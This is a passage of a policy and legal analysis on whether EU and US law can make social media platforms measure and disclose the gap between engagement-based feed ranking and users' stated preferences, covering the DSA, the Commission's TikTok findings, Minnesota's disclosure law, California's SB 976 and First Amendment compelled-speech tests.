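Article 42 requires a large platform to publish its risk assessment, its safeguards, the auditor's report and its own response within three months of receiving that report. The platform may remove confidential information, or details that would weaken the security of its service. It must also publish regular figures on content moderation, which cover decisions such as removing posts but not the everyday order of the feed. Article 42 doesn't require a platform to publish its user surveys, and a platform that has never compared those surveys with its ranking has no result to publish. Regulators and vetted researchers can request more, but the public doesn't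 automatically see what they receive.

### The guidelines on minors

The clearest official statement that platforms should favour users' stated preferences over their behaviour applies to children. Article 28 requires all platforms that minors can use, except those run by small companies, to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" for minors' privacy, safety and security. The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) explain what these measures should involve.

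The guidelines distinguish "implicit engagement-based signals" from "explicit user-provided signals", which correspond closely to engagement signals and stated preferences. Implicit signals "infer user preferences from their activities", such as viewing time and click-through rates. Explicit signals are "user feedback and interactions that indicate users' explicit preferences", including surveys, chosen topics and reports. Under paragraph 65, platforms should "prioritise" explicit signals when recommending content to minors. They should use implicit signals only with safeguards and after assessing whether this is "in the best interests of the minor".

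Other paragraphs concern control over the feed. Minors should be able to reset their recommendations completely, and their feedback should have a "swift, direct and lasting impact" on what they see. Platforms should also explain why they recommended each item, including which signals they used. These explanations would be much more specific than the general statement under Article 27, but they still wouldn't show teenagers how often their feed differs from what they ask for.

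The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Europe Unveils New Evidence-Based Guidelines to Advance Safer Platform Design for Minors* calls this the first regulatory framework to separate the two kinds of signal. The institute had recommended the same distinction in an earlier report, so it isn't neutral about how useful the distinction is.

#### How much is "prioritise"?

The guidelines aren't binding. The Commission describes them as a "significant and meaningful benchmark" that it will use when it applies Article 28, and adds that following them "shall not automatically entail compliance". A platform can choose other measures, but it would have to persuade the Commission that they protect minors well enough.

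The guidelines don't specify how much influence explicit signals need to have, so even a platform that wanted to follow them closely would have to decide this for itself. In the earlier example of a survey term, a model predicted a 0.7 chance that the user would say yes to the photograph and a 0.2 chance for the stranger's claim. Their engagement scores were 0.30 and 0.84, so the photograph ranks first only if the survey term has a weight above 1.08. The platform could give the term a weight of 1, the same as a like, and the stranger's claim would still rank first.

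They also leave it unclear whether such a prediction counts as an explicit signal. A model has predicted what the user would say about each post, perhaps partly from their clicks, but the user hasn't said anything about either one. This affects almost every ranking that uses surveys. If only users' actual answers count, explicit signals will be too scarce to rank most posts, and platforms will have to rely on topic choices and buttons.

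Likes are also hard to classify. A like is an interaction that someone might well regard as an explicit preference, but it is also one of the signals that drive engagement-based ranking. In its later case against TikTok, the Commission grouped liking with watching as engagement.

#### The evidence behind the guidelines

The Commission cites the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues in a footnote, as one of several works supporting the claim that recommender systems may amplify content that is bad for minors' safety. The audit is relevant to amplification in general, but all of its participants were adults in the United States, so it can't show how ranking affects minors in the European Union. Other works in the same footnote deal directly with young people.

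Under the guidelines, platforms should test their recommender systems regularly and consult minors, guardians and independent experts when they do. The guidelines don't call for measuring how far the feed departs from what minors say they want, or for publishing the result. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants the Commission to be clearer about which measurements platforms should use, and suggests surveys of users' experience and long-term experiments that keep a comparison group on the old design.

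The European Parliament has pointed out that the guidelines aren't legally binding and called for improvements, particularly on engagement-based recommendations. In its reply, the European Commission (2026) said it planned to evaluate the guidelines during 2026.

The proposed KIDS Act would make some of these measures compulsory. The Commission proposed it in September 2026, with binding rules on recommender systems and addictive design (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). According to Martin, it would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. The word "solely" could greatly weaken the rule, because a ranking that gives survey responses a small weight doesn't rely solely on engagement but may still put posts in the same order as one that ignores them.

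### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission has begun to apply Articles 34 and 35 to the design of feeds. It first issues preliminary findings that set out why it thinks a company has broken the law. The company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which can include a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

In preliminary findings in February 2026, the European Commission named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's "highly personalised recommender system" as addictive features, and said TikTok hadn't properly assessed how they could harm users (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It considered the existing safeguards ineffective because people could easily dismiss the screen-time tools, and parents needed time and skill to set up the parental controls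 (SCL, *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Daher, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*, 2026).

These findings are only loosely related to the gap between engagement signals and stated preferences. Someone who sets a one-hour limit and then scrolls for three hours has acted against a stated preference, but that preference is about time, not about which posts the feed shows. In the two-selves model, moreish posts produce this kind of gap.

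Meta also received preliminary findings in April 2026, about children under 13 getting onto Instagram and Facebook. Those findings concerned age checks rather than ranking. Further findings in July concerned the design of Meta's feeds.

#### Repeated viewing as a sign of interest

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission addressed the ranking of TikTok's "For You" feed. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed shows people more and more of a subject that interests them. The Commission considers this harmful for subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image.

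Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's objection that when users repeatedly watch or like videos about losing weight, TikTok's system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest" and recommends more. The Commission says that pressing "not interested" may not be enough, because TikTok ranks videos for users "based on viewing time, over their choice to see less".

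That is a direct conflict between an engagement signal and a stated preference. But the legal accusation is that TikTok failed to assess and reduce a risk to people's mental health. The ignored button is relevant to that accusation because TikTok offers it as a safeguard.

Martin reported that officials told journalists this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based ranking. They had deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day", because the harm that concerned them came from repetition. TikTok had identified some of the same problems in its own risk assessments, but the investigators found its analysis and safeguards inadequate.

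According to Martin, the investigators used TikTok's internal documents and data. They also examined roughly 20,000 videos, with advice from psychologists, psychiatrists and system design specialists. One official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". The Commission is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

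Officials also said that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues found relapses in their test of TikTok that are consistent with this claim but don't prove it, because the test accounts had started watching the rejected subject again, and the subjects were cooking, fitness and betting.

TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). Bot Mutiny quotes the company saying it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience". If TikTok has data on what happens to people's feeds after they press the button, it can now submit that data in its reply.

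None of the year's three sets of findings against TikTok, including one in July about minors' accounts, had led to a final decision by early November. In December 2025, TikTok settled a separate dispute over advertising transparency by making binding commitments.

#### Would switching off viewing time help?

The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to recommend videos, make its controls easier to find, and test its algorithm regularly. Relying more on explicit preferences and making controls easier to find would help people who state their preferences.

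Removing viewing time is riskier, because few people use such controls. For everyone else, TikTok would have to rely on likes, comments and shares, which are also engagement signals and are less common. The feed could get worse for people who never press anything, and might give more influence to posts that provoke others to comment.

Repeated viewing arguably does usually show interest. Someone who watches forty videos about sourdough probably wants to see another. The Commission's argument is much stronger when a user has explicitly rejected similar videos, or when the subject is one that people may watch compulsively. TikTok could therefore keep using viewing time as a signal, but let explicit rejections override it and stop using it for sensitive subjects. This would address the conflict the Commission describes while keeping the signal for everyone else, though TikTok would have to classify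 videos reliably.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

Consumer law may soon overlap with some of these rules. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which its *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) presents as a way to tackle unfair commercial practices online. The act would replace an existing directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty specific obligations, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had not yet taken positions when the proposal came out. If they adopt it as drafted, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force.

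Article 10 of the proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise seriously distort their economic behaviour. The DSA already has a similar rule for online platforms, but it excludes practices that consumer and data protection law covers. The new rule would apply to every business with an online interface, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for certain widespread infringements.

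This ban would be difficult to use against a preference gap alone, because showing someone unwelcome posts doesn't necessarily deceive or manipulate them. The case would be stronger if a platform offered a button to show less of a subject and the button had almost no effect, since users would then have a false idea of what they were choosing.

The proposal also covers addictive design. Shortly before its publication, Isola expected it to require effective controls for turning off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. A company could offer such controls without asking people whether they wanted the videos they were shown. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question whether its text is clear and coherent enough to protect consumers effectively.

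### When is a gap evidence of a systemic risk?

Under current law, the preference gap matters mainly because it could help to show several of the systemic risks on Article 34's broad list. The gap itself isn't on the list.

| Listed risk | A gap that might be relevant | What someone would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to minors, public health, or physical and mental wellbeing | People keep getting dieting videos after rejecting them | That seeing so many of them causes serious harm |
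| Harm to public debate or elections | The ranking shows more hostile political posts than people want | That those posts damage debate or voting, and don't just annoy people |
| Discrimination | Posts by one group rank below equally wanted posts by another | That the difference puts members of the group at a real disadvantage |
| Harm to consumer protection | A company says its feed shows what people value, but its own surveys disagree | That the description misleads people or damages their interests as consumers |
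| Illegal content | People reject many of the posts they see | That the posts are illegal |

In each case, the ranking has to be at least part of the cause. Comparing the feed with another one can help establish this. If 15% of the videos in a ranked feed are about dieting, compared with 3% in a feed without profiling, the ranking plausibly explains the difference. Showing that the extra videos harm people takes a different kind of study, such as a randomised experiment that measures mood or eating habits. The harm also has to be probable or severe enough to count as systemic. Twenty people with miserable feeds don't by themselves show a systemic risk.

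The existing evidence on risks to public debate is insufficient. The Twitter audit found more unwanted political posts in ranked feeds, but the seven-week experiment by Gauthier and colleagues found no detectable effect on feelings about the parties. Participants in both studies were Americans, and Article 34 concerns risks in the EU, so a regulator would want similar results from European users.

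The Facebook audit by Agan and colleagues is closer to the evidence a discrimination claim would need, because it found an own-race advantage among posts that people said they wanted equally. Without those stated preferences, Facebook could reply that people were more interested in some friends than in others. But the advantage was small, and the study took place in the United States and India.

In cases about wellbeing, a gap can also help answer a platform's argument that it only gives people what they want, because it can show that they asked for the opposite. But the platform must assess risks to users' health even when there is no gap, such as when a teenager with an eating disorder asks for more dieting videos and gets them.

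The gap is more directly useful under Article 35, which requires a safeguard to be effective once a platform has identified a listed risk and named a control such as "not interested" as the safeguard. The share of rejected videos that keep appearing measures whether it is effective. If people who rejected dieting videos kept seeing them, that would be evidence that the platform had failed to reduce a risk to their health. Article 35 would probably not apply if the same button failed just as badly for bicycle repair videos.

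## What can United States law make platforms disclose?

No American law requires a platform to publish its preference gap, but a Minnesota statute comes closer than anything in the DSA. The state legislature passed the Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act in 2024, and its disclosure rules took effect on 1 July 2025, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *'Speech-police regime'* (2025). The rules require platforms to explain how much users' stated wishes influence the ranking and to publish the results of experiments. An industry lawsuit has kept the state from enforcing them against many of the largest companies. The outcome depends on how far the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, lets a state make companies publish information about their feeds.

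### What Minnesota asks for

The rules are in section 325M.33, the Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025). A platform must post five kinds of information on its website, two of which concern what users want:

- The platform must explain how it "assesses users' expressed preferences regarding content", how it uses those assessments in its ranking, and how it weights them against other signals.
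- It must describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users and give the results for each version it tested. The results must cover how much people viewed or engaged with content that they say is high or low quality, that they say does or doesn't match their expressed preferences, or that breaks the platform's rules.

The rest covers limits on how often one account can contact others, how many notifications people get, and usage statistics, such as the time spent by typical users and by the heaviest users.

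The Minnesota Legislature defines an expressed preference in section 325M.31, *Definitions*, as a "freely given, considered, specific, and unambiguous indication" of what a user wants. A platform can't infer one from time spent, or from comments, reposts and similar actions that people may take on posts they think are poor. Choices that a platform obtains through manipulative design don't count either.

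This definition is very close to what researchers mean by a stated preference. In the bicycle example, the user's answer to "Do you want to see this?" would count as an expressed preference, but their angry reply to the stranger wouldn't. It's unclear whether likes count, because the definition doesn't mention them. A platform could argue that tapping Like is a specific and unambiguous choice. But a quick tap may not be "considered", and the section on statistics lists liking alongside commenting and resharing as a way of reacting to content.

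Minnesota's rule on experiments could reveal the most about the gap. Suppose a platform tests, on some users, a feed that gives survey answers more weight. People say they don't want 30% of the posts they view in the ordinary feed, and 24% in the new one. In a press release, the company could choose to report only that unwanted posts fell by a fifth, much as Meta reported percentage changes in Reels ratings without the underlying shares. Minnesota would require it to publish results for "all experimental conditions". If the ordinary feed counts as one of those conditions, the public would learn the 30% figure as well as the 24%.

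The law defines a user as an account holder located in Minnesota, so the threshold of 1,000 users probably refers to Minnesotans. Large tests would still exceed it easily. Facebook's Reels test, which covered more than 10 million people, would have reached it if one participant in 10,000 lived in the state.

A company could comply and still reveal little, though. The law doesn't require platforms to ask users anything, so one that runs no surveys may have almost nothing to report. It also doesn't prescribe the questions, so a company that does run surveys can word them to get flattering answers. It's unclear whether explaining "how the assessments are weighted" means giving numbers. If it doesn't, a company could truthfully say that it considers survey answers even if they hardly change the order of posts.

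### Why the law has had little effect

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and Snap, sued Minnesota on 30 June 2025, the day before the rules took effect. MediaPost's *Minnesota Delays Enforcing Social Media 'Manipulation' Law* describes the pause the two sides later agreed on. Attorney General Keith Ellison won't enforce the law against NetChoice's members until the judge rules on the association's request for an injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. Written arguments were scheduled to run until 23 January 2026.

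There was no sign of a ruling by July 2026. The case page kept by NetChoice (2025) still listed only the original complaint that month, and Law360's *NetChoice v. Ellison* (2025) showed no decision in May. The law therefore remains in force for companies outside NetChoice, while the members' obligations are mostly unenforced.

The Minnesota Legislature has since amended section 325M.33, but not the parts about preferences or experiments. From 1 July 2027, *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* will also require platforms to explain how they estimate the ages of account holders.

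The same act creates a separate law on children's accounts. *Social Media Platforms; Minor Account Requirements* (Davis, 2026) summarises it as requiring a parent's approval for accounts held by anyone under 16 and barring platforms from showing those users feeds based on their personal information. Feeds can still use the accounts a child has chosen to follow and requests made during the current session, but the act doesn't clearly exempt older requests. A platform might therefore hesitate to keep following a 14-year-old's request from last week to show fewer dieting videos, because using the stored request could make the feed illegal.

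NetChoice's second lawsuit against Minnesota, announced in *Free Speech Online in Minnesota Doesn't Need Government Censorship Labels* (2026), is easy to confuse with the first. It concerns section 325M.335, a 2025 law that makes platforms show a mental health warning whenever someone signs in. NetChoice states in its *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that it is challenging only the warnings. The warning law is the one that Hoggard's *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked* (2026) reported was on hold. In August the state was still asking the judge to dismiss the case, according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate* (2026).

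### When can a government make a company speak?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The Supreme Court held in 1943 that public schools couldn't force children to salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance. Companies have this protection too. But courts apply different tests to different kinds of speech, so they generally accept rules that require restaurants to print calorie counts and drug makers to list side effects.

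| Test | What it usually covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Required statements about a company's own goods or services | The statement is "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a government interest, and not unduly burdensome |
| *Central Hudson* | Limits on commercial speech, such as a ban on certain advertisements | The limit directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than it needs to |
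| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate or restrict the content of most other speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

The most lenient test is named after Zauderer, a lawyer whose advertisement promised that clients who lost their cases would owe no fees but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require such advertisements to disclose the possible costs.

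The choice of test often decides the case, because governments usually win under *Zauderer* and lose under strict scrutiny. Most of the argument is therefore about whether the required statement is commercial speech. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026), which defends the warning labels, lists three factors that the Supreme Court considers: whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. No single factor is decisive.

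Minnesota argues that using social media is a commercial transaction even though people don't pay for it. It points out that X's terms of service say users accept advertising "in exchange for" access. If a court agrees, a statement about what the feed does for its users would look more like information about a product.

### Is a feed the platform's own speech?

NetChoice's case against the disclosure law depends heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision. Florida and Texas had passed laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws might apply to. But the majority also said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does when choosing articles.

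In a footnote, the majority said it did not address algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online" and give people what they appear to want, regardless of any content standards, so this reasoning does not cover them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in a separate opinion about an algorithm that automatically shows each user whatever it predicts they will like.

Engagement-based ranking resembles the feeds described in that footnote, but few real feeds match the description exactly. Platforms remove posts that break their rules before ranking the rest, and Cunningham and colleagues found that most platforms give substantial weight to quality scores. Lower courts have had to decide how to treat feeds that combine a company's standards with predictions based on users' behaviour.

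#### California's law on feeds for minors

The leading case concerns California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, which bans "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. The ban now applies only when the company knows that a user is a minor, but from January 2027 companies must also assess users' ages.

Under the law, a feed is addictive if the platform selects or prioritises posts based even partly on information provided by the user or associated with the user or their device. The definition does not require anyone to become addicted. The law exempts a feed when the user "expressly and unambiguously" asked the platform to show, block, or move up or down particular posts or a particular creator's posts.

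The distinction between behaviour and explicit requests is similar, but not identical, to the one between engagement signals and stated preferences. The table gives a likely reading of the law for a 15-year-old whose parents haven't consented.

| Why the platform shows a bicycle repair video | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| The viewer watched several similar videos | Banned |
| The viewer follows the person who made it | Allowed |
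| The viewer asked for this creator's videos to appear higher | Allowed |
| The viewer asked for more videos about bicycles | Unclear, because this isn't a request for a particular video or creator |
| A model predicts that the viewer would say "yes" if a survey asked whether they wanted it | Banned |

The last row covers how most platforms currently use surveys. A predicted survey answer isn't an express request, so California law would treat it like a predicted click.

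NetChoice, a trade association, challenged SB 976 first. In December 2024 a federal trial judge, Edward Davila, refused to block the rules on feeds. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld most of that decision in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025). One reason was that feeds differ from company to company, so NetChoice couldn't argue for its members unless they took part. Meta, TikTok and Google then brought their own cases, with evidence about how their systems work.

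The companies lost the first round on 5 August 2026, when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Judge Davila considered their claim that a personalised feed conveys a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". The judge found that the companies don't decide what is interesting but rely on a score built from predicted engagement. The feed is therefore "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests", not a message from the company.

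The companies replied that people design these systems and choose their goals, including maximising engagement. Davila wasn't persuaded that choosing such a goal expresses anything. The judge contrasted that choice with rules against hate speech or nudity, which people write because they disapprove of the content. SB 976 leaves companies free to apply those rules, and the judge treated applying them as a separate stage from personalisation.

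In practice the stages are harder to separate. Many platforms combine quality scores and predicted likes in a single weighted sum, and people choose the weights, which affect everyone's feed. A team that makes a reply count ten times as much as a like has decided to favour posts that start conversations, as an editor might, though it may not be sending a message. The ruling is more convincing for a system that only predicts viewing time than for one whose engineers weigh several ideas of what a good feed should contain.

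The order is also preliminary, so the companies could still win on appeal or with more evidence. Decisions from California don't bind the judge in Minnesota, which is in a different federal circuit.

Even if other courts follow this reasoning, NetChoice would lose only part of its argument against disclosure. It would find it harder to argue that a report on a behaviour-based feed exposes editorial decisions. But the company would still have to write and publish the report, and a company can object to publishing a statement even when it describes something that isn't speech, such as the amount of salt in a soup.

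### Which disclosures have courts allowed?

Platforms' best precedent against disclosure laws is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision. California had required large platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such content. X sued, and the court found that the reports probably weren't commercial speech, because the law made companies reveal their opinions on controversial subjects in categories the state had picked. It applied strict scrutiny and concluded that California would probably lose. The court also rejected the idea that a law qualifies for a lighter test simply because its purpose is transparency.

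For similar reasons, a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction blocking Colorado from making companies tell minors about the alleged health effects of their platforms. *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Martínez, 2025) described the companies as "likely engaged in expressive speech" and treated the disclosures as non-commercial. The order applied strict scrutiny, according to *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (Mealey's, 2025), and the state has appealed.

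An earlier ruling on SB 976 should worry supporters of a ratings statistic most. The law originally required companies to publish how many minors used their services each year and how many of them had a parent's consent for an addictive feed. These figures expressed no opinion, yet Judge Davila, who refused to protect the feeds themselves, blocked the requirement in December 2024. He saw no reason why telling the public how many minors used a platform would reduce the harm the law was meant to address.

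Other courts have been more favorable to disclosure requirements. Minnesota cites *Volokh v. James*, in which a federal appeals court in New York concluded in 2025 that a neutral requirement to disclose moderation policies regulates commercial speech. It also cites *X.AI v. Bonta*, a March 2026 ruling by a different California judge on a law that makes developers of generative AI publish summaries of their training data. That judge considered the disclosure commercial because it gave people information they needed to decide whether to use the service.

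Minnesota also overstates *Moody* when it claims that the Supreme Court treated the Florida and Texas laws as regulating commercial speech. The majority mentioned *Zauderer* when discussing provisions that required platforms to explain to users why they had removed a post. It treated platforms' choices about how to select and arrange posts as protected expression.

These decisions are not fully consistent, but the laws differed in what they demanded. A company that publishes its existing moderation policy is describing its service in its own words. The California reporting law also required companies to take a position on what counts as extremism, and Colorado's law required them to pass on the state's view of a scientific dispute. Publishing a survey result requires neither, though the ruling on SB 976's user counts shows that a requirement to disclose a neutral number can still fail in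 court.

### Could a state require a statistic on user ratings?

Suppose a state required each large platform to publish a statement like "Surveyed users did not want 22% of the political posts in the ranked feed, compared with 16% in the chronological feed." These figures come from the Twitter audit.

#### The case for the lighter test

The sentence describes how well a service performs for its users. It doesn't define hate speech, take a side on mental health or tell anyone to stop using the service. In this respect it resembles a calorie count, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites a 2009 decision that treated calorie counts on New York City menus as commercial speech because they help customers choose. Similarly, a user who learns that the ranked feed contains more unwanted political posts can switch to the other feed in the same app.

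The companies' own claims strengthen this argument. In the SB 976 case, a YouTube executive told the court that the system predicts what will be "relevant, enjoyable, and valuable" to each user. Meta said it tells users that what they see reflects their interests and preferences. Users are well placed to judge whether that is true. Requiring platforms to publish survey results would add a missing fact to a claim they already make, as Ohio's rule did for the lawyer's advertisement.

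NetChoice also raises trade secrets, objecting that Minnesota would make companies reveal their algorithms, "their most valuable, closely guarded tools". Disclosing an average rating would not reveal a system's weights, its code or how it makes predictions. The objection is stronger against Minnesota's demand that companies explain how they weight signals.

#### The case for strict scrutiny

In its complaint, quoted in MediaPost's *Minnesota Transparency Law Violates First Amendment, NetChoice Argues*, NetChoice argues that a state has no more right to demand a platform's algorithms than to demand that a newspaper explain how its editors make their choices. A law requiring platforms to publish a ratings statistic would be most like one that made a newspaper survey its readers every month and print the share of articles they hadn't wanted. Most American judges would strike down the newspaper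 law even if the figure were accurate.

The reason is that it would put pressure on editors. In the earlier flood example, each unwelcome correction would make the platform's published number worse, and the company could improve the number by dropping the corrections. The state would be discouraging an editorial choice without telling anyone what to publish. Paul Taske, a lawyer at NetChoice, argued to The Minnesota Star Tribune that the government can't do indirectly what it can't do directly. NetChoice claims in its complaint that the law "weaponizes transparency to compel speech", according to MLex's *NetChoice sues Minnesota over social media disclosure law* (2025).

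Calorie counts also put pressure on restaurants, which may change their recipes to get a lower number. But recipes aren't speech, so the comparison works only if the feed isn't speech either. The footnote in *Moody* and the August order in California matter most on this point. A state that publishes the flaws of a personalised feed is pressuring a company over its product if the feed just reflects the user's behaviour, but is pressuring an editor if the feed is closer to a newspaper's front page.

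The choice of baseline or label can also keep a required statistic from being neutral. The same feed can look good or bad depending on the baseline. If a legislature required only a comparison with the best available posts, every platform would appear to be failing its users. A platform could reasonably complain that it had to publish the state's opinion as a number. The label "posts that surveyed users said they did not want" would report survey answers without accusing the platform of anything, as "manipulative posts" would.

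#### Which argument is stronger?

The case for applying *Zauderer* is somewhat stronger for a plainly worded comparison of two feeds. The number concerns the company's own service, users can act on it, and the company can publish its own explanation beside it. The main difference from the user counts in SB 976 is that knowing which feed users prefer might help someone choose a feed, whereas knowing how many teenagers use an app doesn't. A state would have a stronger case if it justified the statistic as consumer information than if it claimed the statistic would improve public debate, because ratings provide little evidence of that.

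The advantage isn't large. It would be smaller for a feed that applies many editorial standards, and in a court bound by *X Corp. v. Bonta*, where a judge could decide that a report on how people feel about posts isn't part of any transaction. Minnesota can argue that its warning labels appear when someone signs in, much like a notice at a shop counter. A number on a separate web page is further from the point of sale, but so were the AI training data summaries in *X.AI v. Bonta*.

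Minnesota's law will be harder to defend than this hypothetical one. It requires platforms to explain how they assess "the quality of content", which looks a lot like asking for their views on what is worth reading. NetChoice also calls the phrase too vague to follow. Jane Kirtley, who teaches media law at the University of Minnesota, told The Minnesota Star Tribune that vagueness challenges have succeeded before, because people who can't tell what a law forbids may censor themselves. Another problem is that the required statistics on use cover "all platform account holders", so a company would have to publish figures about users around the world to satisfy one state.

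Those weaknesses need not invalidate the whole section. After *Moody*, anyone who challenges an entire law on free speech grounds must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, which is difficult when the law contains several different requirements. Minnesota courts can also usually strike out one provision and keep the others. The requirement to disclose experiment results, which is the most useful one for measuring the gap, mainly covers facts about what users saw and how they responded, so it could survive even if courts strike out the requirement to explain quality.

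Some free speech advocates disagree with the platforms about disclosure laws. In *Moody*, the Knight First Amendment Institute urged the Supreme Court to strike down the rules that forced platforms to carry posts but leave room for carefully drawn transparency laws (*In Cases Involving Florida and Texas Social Media Laws, Knight Institute Urges*, 2023).

### Misleading claims and federal bills

States can also sue platforms for misleading the public, which raises fewer constitutional problems because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading claims about a product. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled the public about the safety of its platforms and imposed a civil penalty of $375 million, according to a brief from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. A company might face a similar case if it told users that its feed showed them what they wanted when its own surveys showed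 otherwise.

Investigations, lawsuits and leaks can also make internal surveys public. The brief cites Meta research in which about 70% of teenage girls reported seeing "too much" content that leads people to compare their appearance unfavourably with others'. That is a stated preference about the feed, and the public learned of it without any law on ranking disclosures. But figures disclosed this way come out years late and one company at a time, and a company that makes no claims about its feed has less to fear from this kind of exposure.

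Congress has not created a general duty. In June 2026, Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026) described it as continuing to try and fail to pass even a children's privacy law, while the states kept adding their own. Earlier bills on platform transparency also stalled:

- The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, introduced in the Senate in 2022 and again in 2023, would have made platforms share data with approved researchers. Neither version passed.
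- The Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate in July 2024, but the House didn't vote on it before the session ended. It would have required the largest platforms to publish yearly reports on risks to minors, based on independent audits.

The Senate's version of the second bill would also have required platforms to offer a feed that used someone's personal data only if they had provided it for that purpose. That feed could have used a person's saved topics but not their viewing history. Neither bill would have required companies to report how often people get posts they say they don't want.

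## Can audit findings justify a duty to disclose the gap?

Existing audits are strong enough to justify making very large platforms measure the preference gap and publish the result. They are too weak to show that any particular platform is failing its users today. The argument for a duty to disclose has five premises:

1. Audits show a real gap on at least some large platforms.
2. The gap matters to users or the public.
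3. Platforms can measure it far better than outsiders can.
4. Publishing it would change something.
5. The costs are acceptable.

The fourth premise is the weakest, and the fifth depends on what exactly platforms would have to publish.

### Is there a gap worth knowing about?

In the Twitter audit, users rejected more of the political posts in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, although they slightly preferred the ranked feed overall. Facebook's survey of Reels viewers also found a mismatch between the interests its older rules inferred and what viewers said.

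Meta had noticed a related pattern years earlier. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide to regulating recommender systems by experts the Knight-Georgetown Institute convened, quotes a 2018 note by Mark Zuckerberg. He wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content", and called the pattern natural. Moehring and colleagues reply that ranking by engagement rewards people for making such posts, so the pattern is partly the company's doing.

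At least some large platforms have had a gap between engagement signals and users' stated preferences. Nobody outside the companies knows how big it is now, and no audit has compared people's ratings of two feeds on YouTube or TikTok.

Many gaps are too small to matter. Someone who sees three extra unwelcome posts in every hundred loses a few seconds. A gap matters more if the unwelcome posts are all about one subject or go mostly to a few people, as when a recovering gambler keeps seeing betting tips. It also matters to anyone choosing between two feeds in the same app, especially if the company says the default shows what people value.

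Users can judge the posts they see, but to compare two feeds they would have to use both for a while, and the news would change in the meantime. This weakens any argument by a platform that users can judge a feed by looking at it. The case for disclosure is weaker for the public as a whole, because ratings provide little evidence of a feed's effects on people who never use it.

### Accusing a platform and asking it a question

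Suppose a few residents test their tap water with home kits and find lead. Their results would justify making the water company test the supply and publish what it finds, but not fining the company, because the kits may be unreliable and the residents may all live in old houses.

To prove that a platform fails its users, an auditor would need a recent and representative sample of feeds, a fair baseline, and evidence that the ranking caused the difference. No published audit has all of these. But an auditor needs only a credible sign of a problem that the platform could easily check to show that the platform should answer a question.

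A duty to disclose can reasonably rest on weaker evidence than a fine because imposing it by mistake does less damage. Suppose the existing audits make it 40% likely that any similar platform has a worrying gap. Fining ten such platforms would punish about six that had done nothing wrong. Surveying the users of all ten would cost each company a little and show which platforms, probably about four, have the gap.

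#### Would this justify any demand at all?

Critics could object that almost anything might be a problem, so a standard this low would let a government demand any disclosure it wanted. For example, if a researcher interviewed thirty people and found that heavy users of an app cook worse dinners, the government could require the company to report on its users' cooking.

The objection is a good one if a suspicion is all it takes. A demand should therefore meet four further conditions:

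- The finding comes from a study with a fair comparison, and there is other evidence pointing the same way.
- The company has the data already or could collect it cheaply, and outsiders couldn't.
- The answer is a fact about how the company's own service performs.
- Somebody could do something with the answer, and no narrower disclosure would serve them as well.

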